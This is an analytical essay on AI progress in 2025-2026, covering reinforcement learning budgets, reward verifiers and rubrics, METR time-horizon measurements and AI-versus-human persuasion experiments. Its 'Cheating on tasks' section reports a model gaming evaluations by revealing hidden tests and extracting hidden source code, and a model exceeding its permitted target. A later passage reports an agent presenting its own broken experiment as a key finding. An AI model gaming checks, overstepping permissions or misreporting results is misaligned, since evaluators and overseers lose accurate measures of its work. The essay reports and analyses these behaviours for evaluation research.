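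Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning should get an ever-growing share of the training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fits its predictions to small models, concludes that the share should increase as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most. Neither finding is based on training at budgets close to those of leading developers. The two stages seem to support each other, though. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that lowering a model's pretraining loss improved its results from later reinforcement learning.

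So the premise holds well for late 2024 and 2025, when post-training produced large gains on nearly unchanged base models. For 2026, it is safer to say that developers put much more into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, while also getting more out of pretraining. Reinforcement learning also covers more than practice on checkable tasks, since Kaplan includes the training that makes a model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in the same stage.

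### Whether the gains will slow

If agents improved because developers scaled up a kind of training that used little compute, they may improve more slowly once it uses a lot. Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of only about 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 200, and a third time to 1,100. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by almost ten.

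The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this scaling is approaching its limits. According to Epoch AI, he thinks developers would then have to rely on giving models more time to think, which raises the cost of every task, whereas training is paid for only once. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. A job that is too expensive to give an agent this year may therefore be affordable soon.

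That reply is about the price of a given ability, and Ord could accept it while still expecting the best agents to improve more slowly. A stronger objection is that his argument concerns compute, and developers have also been finding better ways to use it. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, and he credits rapid progress in algorithms. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, but many of that year's gains evidently didn't depend on using all the available chips.

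Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, where they call it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. They say it is unclear to what extent further progress depends on better pretraining. So the arithmetic of tenfold increases is sound, but it limits growth only if methods don't improve. A slowdown would give AI persuasion more time to reach skilled human level before AI agents do.

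### Tasks without a simple checker

A program can easily check whether software passes its tests, but grading an answer in ordinary English is harder because "about two weeks" and "roughly a fortnight" should earn the same reward. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that checkers built from fixed rules apply to few problems even in structured subjects, and that results can get worse as developers add free-form training data from different fields.

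Their solution is to replace the rules with a language model, called a verifier, that compares each attempt with a reference answer. The verifier bases the reward on how likely the attempt is to be correct, instead of giving only 1 or 0. Training with a 7-billion-parameter verifier enabled a model of the same size to beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times as large, by 8.6%.

Yu and colleagues train a model without a verifier. They let the model reason about a question, replace its answer with the reference answer, and measure how probable the model finds each fragment of that answer, since good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. They average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the result too sensitive to a single fragment. For instance, three fragments with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the average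 only to 0.55 but multiplies the product by five. They then subtract the score the answer gets with no reasoning, so they reward only the improvement from reasoning. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the method raised a small model's average from 44.9 to 56.1, slightly above the 54.7 it reached with a rule-based checker.

These methods still need a correct answer to compare with. A rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, removes that requirement. For a question about a child's fever, it might give points for asking the child's age, naming the symptoms that need urgent care and avoiding an unsafe dose. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each question and had a model grade the attempts against it. Compared with training on a judge's single overall rating, their best version improved scores by up to 31%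 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, which may explain some of the difference between the two results, but the gain on multiple-choice questions suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

Rubrics and verifiers bring reinforcement learning closer to the skills that persuasion needs. *Writing-Zero* (2025) already applies GRPO to writing, which has no single right answer. A developer could write a rubric for a fundraising letter that gives points for naming the reader's likely objection, answering it and asking for a specific sum. A model could then practise against the rubric, much as a coding agent practises against tests, even if nobody intended to train a persuasive model. It would learn to write letters that score well, which may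 not be the letters that make people donate. To train the model to persuade real people, the developer would have to reward changes in their attitudes or behaviour.

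## How much autonomous competence has grown

Agents can now complete far longer tasks in tests than they could in 2024. The argument for a reversal also depends on these tests measuring autonomous competence in general. That is harder to establish, because most of the tests consist of tasks that a program can grade.

### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a definite test of success. The set METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

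METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

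The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to this decline. METR gives the formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is a slope. The larger β is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

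Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 3-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 48-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is about 23%. For an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, the task must be ln(4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, which makes it about 2.4 hours long.

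| Task length | Predicted success (12-hour horizon, slope 0.6) |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 3 hours | 77% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 23% |
| 160 hours | 10% |

The same agent would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than four minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. METR's actual curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, is shallower than this agent's, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

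A 50% success rate at a given task length can include some tasks that an agent always passes and others that it always fails. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably passes could get much more out of it than the 50% figure suggests.

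The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours.

### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, or nearly sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days for models released since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth a year.

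The table gives estimates from that revision, with Claude Opus 4.6 added:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
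| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Only the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction. Even so, the horizon grew more than a hundredfold in the 21 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6.

Autonomous competence grew faster than some well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

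In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in the same update that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One of the contributors is Beth Barnes, who wrote the 2021 forecast about persuasion. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is still doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow from 40 hours to 160, a working month, in a little over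 seven months.

So measured ability has risen fast. The faster growth since 2024 coincides with developers' move towards reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but METR's choice of tasks explains part of the increase in growth. The January revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

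Some doublings are also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was at the low end of this range, so part of the very fast growth that followed probably needed little extra ability. The later growth from 1 hour to 12 was above the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

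### Too few long tasks

METR's January set included 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, none of them longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and had estimated the rest. When a model passes most of the tasks in a set, its horizon depends heavily on the few it fails and on how long METR thinks those would take a person.

Those lengths are rough. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are also more likely to be overestimated, because a task can get to the top of the list by being long or by being overestimated. Allowing for this would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

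Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had really failed, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so fitting a few failures on very easy tasks makes it slope gently everywhere and reach 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high and then drop steeply. Results on long tasks would normally constrain that end of the curve, but the set had very few of them.

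A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning problems on which it did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

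Most of these problems make recent horizons look too long. But a horizon that doubles every 89 to 131 days recovers from a 40% reduction in two or three months. These problems therefore matter much more to the figure for any one model than to the conclusion that agents have improved enormously.

### Cheating on tasks

A model can also get a passing score without doing the task. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some submissions, it included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

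METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model wasn't significantly better at software and research than the best models of its time.

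The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 24, which is more than a year of progress even at a doubling every 89 days. So the result depends far more on how cheating is treated than on the choice of curve.

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems the fairest of the three for measuring autonomous competence. Someone who leaves an agent alone with a job needs the job done, and a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. The rule may understate an agent's ability, though, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

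Cheating is an expected result of training that rewards whatever passes a check. Developers can fix the checks and train against particular kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on one kind of rule-breaking, but exploiting a hidden test is a different kind.

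### Clean tests and messy jobs

Even when a model passes a task without cheating, the result may be less informative to an employer than it seems. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed were new to them. An 8-hour horizon therefore means roughly what a new employee or freelancer could do in 8 hours, which can be much less than someone who knows the project could do in that time. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole. For example, code can pass every test but be too badly documented for a colleague to maintain.

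METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons differ in length. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent with a 10-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another occupation.

AI companies now have some figures of their own. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how unevenly the company's agents perform in its research. OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

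In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates the best model's 80% time horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both kinds of work, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

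These ratios are uncertain. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on an index of many other benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. An 80% horizon is also a harsh standard for real requests, some of which may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80%. Naam discusses both objections. I am cautious about any particular ratio, but the companies' data support METR's warning that real work is much harder for agents than its tests.

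AI is quickly getting better at some ordinary computer work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the rubric they would use for an employee, where 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

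Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer had drawn a clean one. The agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment.

But a score of 65% may not show that some tasks are nearly ready to hand over to AI. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

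The next round came within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that an employer could accept an agent's work as it stands.

### Research without a marking scheme

Research is a harder test, because a researcher has to decide what is worth trying and whether the result means anything. Hong and colleagues report that in Epoch's tests, agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It completed the experiment but evidently misunderstood the result, presenting these failures as a key finding about the models.

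METR's November update also includes tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it, so Newsroom America's report that the researchers considered none of the designs useful may be too harsh. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

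The change in METR's rating suggests that agents' judgment is improving. But according to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends to remain hard to establish for work that is hard to check. Good judgment in one part of research may also not carry over to another. An agent might design a useful test of AI and still fail to notice, as GPT-6 Astra did, that its own experiment is broken.

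Developers also report that agents help with their own research. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

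If METR is right, agents are doing a great deal of valuable work outside tests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the speed-up already meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. But METR's assessment is weaker evidence of autonomous competence, since Anthropic's researchers direct the agents and can discard what doesn't work. A researcher who starts ten agents may get much more done than before even if only three return something useful, but a manager who had to leave one agent alone with one project would fare worse.

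### Which weaknesses remain

On well-specified software tasks, agents no longer lose their way after a few minutes' worth of work, as unreliable agents mostly did in 2024. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the logistic curve predicts success on roughly 70–80% of tasks that take a person a full working day, depending on the slope. Professionals also fail some of METR's tasks, and METR leaves out those failures when it calculates how long a task takes. So agents have arguably reached skilled human level on day-long tasks of this kind, but not yet on month-long ones.

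In March 2026 METR noted that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. People make mistakes too, on between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks according to research METR mentions, but an agent working alone has nobody else to catch its mistakes.

METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, continued growth at that rate would eventually produce an agent that people can trust with a day's work 99% of the time, though much later than one that succeeds half the time.

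It is less clear that the faults in judgment will disappear in this way. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in the newest models are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts), which makes them harder to describe. The failures in Epoch's tests fit that account. One agent mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery, and another crammed too much information into a graph. A person who knows the subject can catch such mistakes quickly, but an agent working alone may base the next week's work on them.

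These weaknesses are most serious in work that a program can't easily check, so the measurements only partly represent autonomous competence in general. If AI had still not reached skilled human level at persuasion by late 2026, it would have reached that level first at day-long, well-specified software tasks, but not at long projects as a whole.

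## Whether newer models persuade better

By late 2025, AI had reached skilled human level at persuading people by text chat, beating debating champions and professional fundraisers in a contest. The best agents still failed about half the tasks that take a professional five hours, so persuasion by text chat reached skilled human level first. It is much less clear whether AI is still getting more persuasive. Agents can now complete tasks more than a hundred times as long as GPT-4o could, but experiments that allow some comparison of how well older and newer models persuade mostly find a difference of a few points or none.

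### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on three questions scored from 0 to 100. The listener then exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for the policy, and rated it again. Software assigned partners at random and did not tell listeners whether theirs was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. In all, 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 conversations.

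The human persuaders were much better prepared than those in earlier experiments. They included 132 ordinary members of the public and 87 of the best performers from a separate tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group except the public won £1,000.

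AI beat all of them:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

AI's own effect is the sum of the two middle columns, about 12.9 points. AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

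An average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in those experiments. Their method pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group's average, which could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

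Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points.

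These results look like a large improvement on the parity with humans that Hölbling and colleagues found in experiments up to 2025. But many of those experiments used much older models or single messages, so some of the improvement must come from better models and some from the contest giving AI more opportunity to persuade. The contest is therefore better evidence of how persuasive AI was in 2025 and 2026 than of how quickly it improved.

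### Speed and volume

Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI models wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to messages of about 51 words and made them wait about 92 seconds before each one. Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

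With the limits in place, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points. Their enjoyment fell by about half as much, and they found the AI more human. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes mainly from supplying more information.

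That explanation is probably right about why AI beat people who had to type, but the number of claims can't be all that matters. If coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The limited AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. So the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose their facts better or because listeners warmed to them. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

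A reply of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. A canvasser on a doorstep can therefore convey information about four times as fast as the canvassers in this text-only contest, and can also use tone and expression. The platform also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. AI's lead might shrink a great deal in spoken conversation, or AI with a good voice might keep it.

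AI persuades at the level of skilled humans even without a speed advantage. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it tied with people who had competed internationally for years and then received coaching. Speed took AI beyond that level, though it may seem unfair to count speed as skill, especially as METR's time horizon gives an agent no credit for working faster than a person.

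### Donations and fading effects

Listeners can agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would donate money. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

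In the June 2026 version of the paper, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 17.2 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. Listeners also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about fundraising techniques, such as helping a donor plan when and how to give, though Claude's instructions covered only one of those techniques.

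Persuading someone to hand over part of an unexpected pound is much easier than persuading them to set up a monthly payment. Still, the result counters the objection that AI's advantage in information would be useless when people had to act. The canvassers were doing almost their normal job, except that they had to type.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners back, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after the typical one in the third. AI's effect on agreement had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1, and AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

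This supports Barnes's concern in 2021 that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they go on to believe. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Costello and colleagues, in which belief in conspiracy theories was still lower after two months, because five to ten months is much longer. People may also hear new arguments about immigration or pensions every week, but seldom hear a detailed rebuttal of a conspiracy theory they believe.

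The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially, so the follow-up gives no reason to think that people are better at changing minds permanently. It does make being the best persuader in a 14-minute chat less important, for both people and AI.

### Older and newer models in the same contest

The contest included six models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6), two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.4), one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and one from xAI (Grok 4.20). The Claude and GPT pairs each allow a comparison between an older and a newer model from the same company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders, followed by the other four. GPT-5.4 apparently did not improve on GPT-4o enough to rank with the Claude models. Yet METR put the time horizon of GPT-4o at 5 minutes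 and of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

The dates of the experiments allow a rougher test. The typical conversation in the first two took place around November 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the typical one in the third, which used three models, around April 2026. The first two therefore probably used Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third used the three newer models.

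Including the third experiment lowers AI's average effect from about 13.9 points to 12.9, though it should have raised the average if the newer models were much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues see no meaningful difference between the experiments, and a fall of this size doesn't show that the newer models were worse. Some listeners took part in more than one experiment and discussed the same policy twice, which may have left them less room to change their views.

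Over about the same period, METR's longest measured time horizon more than tripled. The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar change over a longer period, with models going from completing fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to completing more than 40% later. The contest provides no evidence that persuasion improved at a comparable rate.

However, this contest could have missed a moderate improvement. The 95% intervals for AI's lead over the expert groups extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimate, so the margin for the difference between two such estimates from separate experiments is about √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points. A real gain of 2 points, nearly half of AI's lead over the elite debaters, might well have gone undetected, but the contest was very unlikely to miss a doubling of that lead.

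An earlier experiment by members of the same group supports the same conclusion. According to *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, GPT-4o shifted agreement by nearly 12 points, the newer GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by about 9. These numbers shouldn't be subtracted from the later ones because the issues were different, but GPT-4o's effect was already about as large as the average in the 2026 contest. If GPT-4o could also have beaten elite debaters at that time, AI reached skilled human level at typed persuasion well before the contest showed it.

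### Grok 4 as a fixed point

A better way to measure progress is to test old and new models on the same people with the same arguments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes close, because it tested one model in both of its experiments.

They recruited 19,145 people in two waves and tested seven models. In August 2025 they used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. In November they replaced all but Grok 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The models argued about two American policies: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A placebo group mostly watched an unrelated video. The main measure was the change in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side.

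In August the models beat campaign advertisements on both issues. On tuition fees, they raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement that Chen and colleagues had tested in an earlier study. The advertisements were easier to beat than a debating champion because they lasted less than a minute and could not answer questions, whereas a conversation could last more than eight minutes.

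The models' effects on the minimum wage were as follows, in percentage points:

| Company's models | August effect | Lead over Grok 4 | November effect | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 11.7 | −1.0 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| xAI: Grok 4 both times | 12.7 | | 10.7 | |

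The two columns of effects don't reliably show whether Claude and Gemini improved, because the task also changed between August and November. Claude's effect hardly rose and Gemini's fell, but Grok 4's fell too, by 2.0 points. Chen and colleagues had tested the same Grok model both times because xAI had released no successor, so the most likely reason for its drop is the change in task. In August the models argued against a higher minimum wage to everybody, including people who already opposed it. In November each model argued against whatever the participant believed, so some people heard the case for a higher wage and others the case against, and nobody could give a neutral answer beforehand.

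The lead over Grok 4 allows for anything that made all the models more or less persuasive by the same amount. Claude's lead grew by 2.8 points and GPT's by 4.8. To see whether chance could explain this, we can combine the standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would vary if Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants. In August the standard error was 1.2 points for Claude and 1.1 for Grok 4. In November it was 1.4 for each. If the estimates are independent, their squares add:

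standard error of Claude's gain = √(1.2² + 1.1² + 1.4² + 1.4²) = 2.6 points

The 95% interval for Claude's gain of 2.8 points therefore runs from about −2.2 to 7.8, which includes zero. For GPT, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 9.7.

This calculation is a little too cautious. Within each wave, Chen and colleagues compared every model with the same placebo group, so any error from an unusual placebo group would shift all the effects equally and cancel out of the differences between models. Given the group sizes, accounting for this lowers the standard errors of those differences by roughly a fifth to a quarter. GPT's gain then looks unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude's is still uncertain.

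The November figures combine two opposite arguments, but this makes little difference. Among people who supported a higher minimum wage and heard the case against it, Claude's lead over Grok 4 was 6.0 points and GPT's was 3.8, the same as in the combined figures. The August and November participants still differ, because the August experiment also included people who already opposed the increase and so could not switch to opposing it.

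The choice of scale matters more. Chen and colleagues also measured attitudes on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so they could detect a move from strong to mild support as well as a change of sides. When Grok 4 argued against a higher minimum wage, its effect on this scale rose from 0.46 to 0.56 between the waves, though its effect on the percentage of people taking that side fell. Claude made no progress relative to Grok 4 on this scale, with an effect 1.26 times as large in both August and November. GPT made only a little, going from 1.13 to 1.24 times Grok 4's effect.

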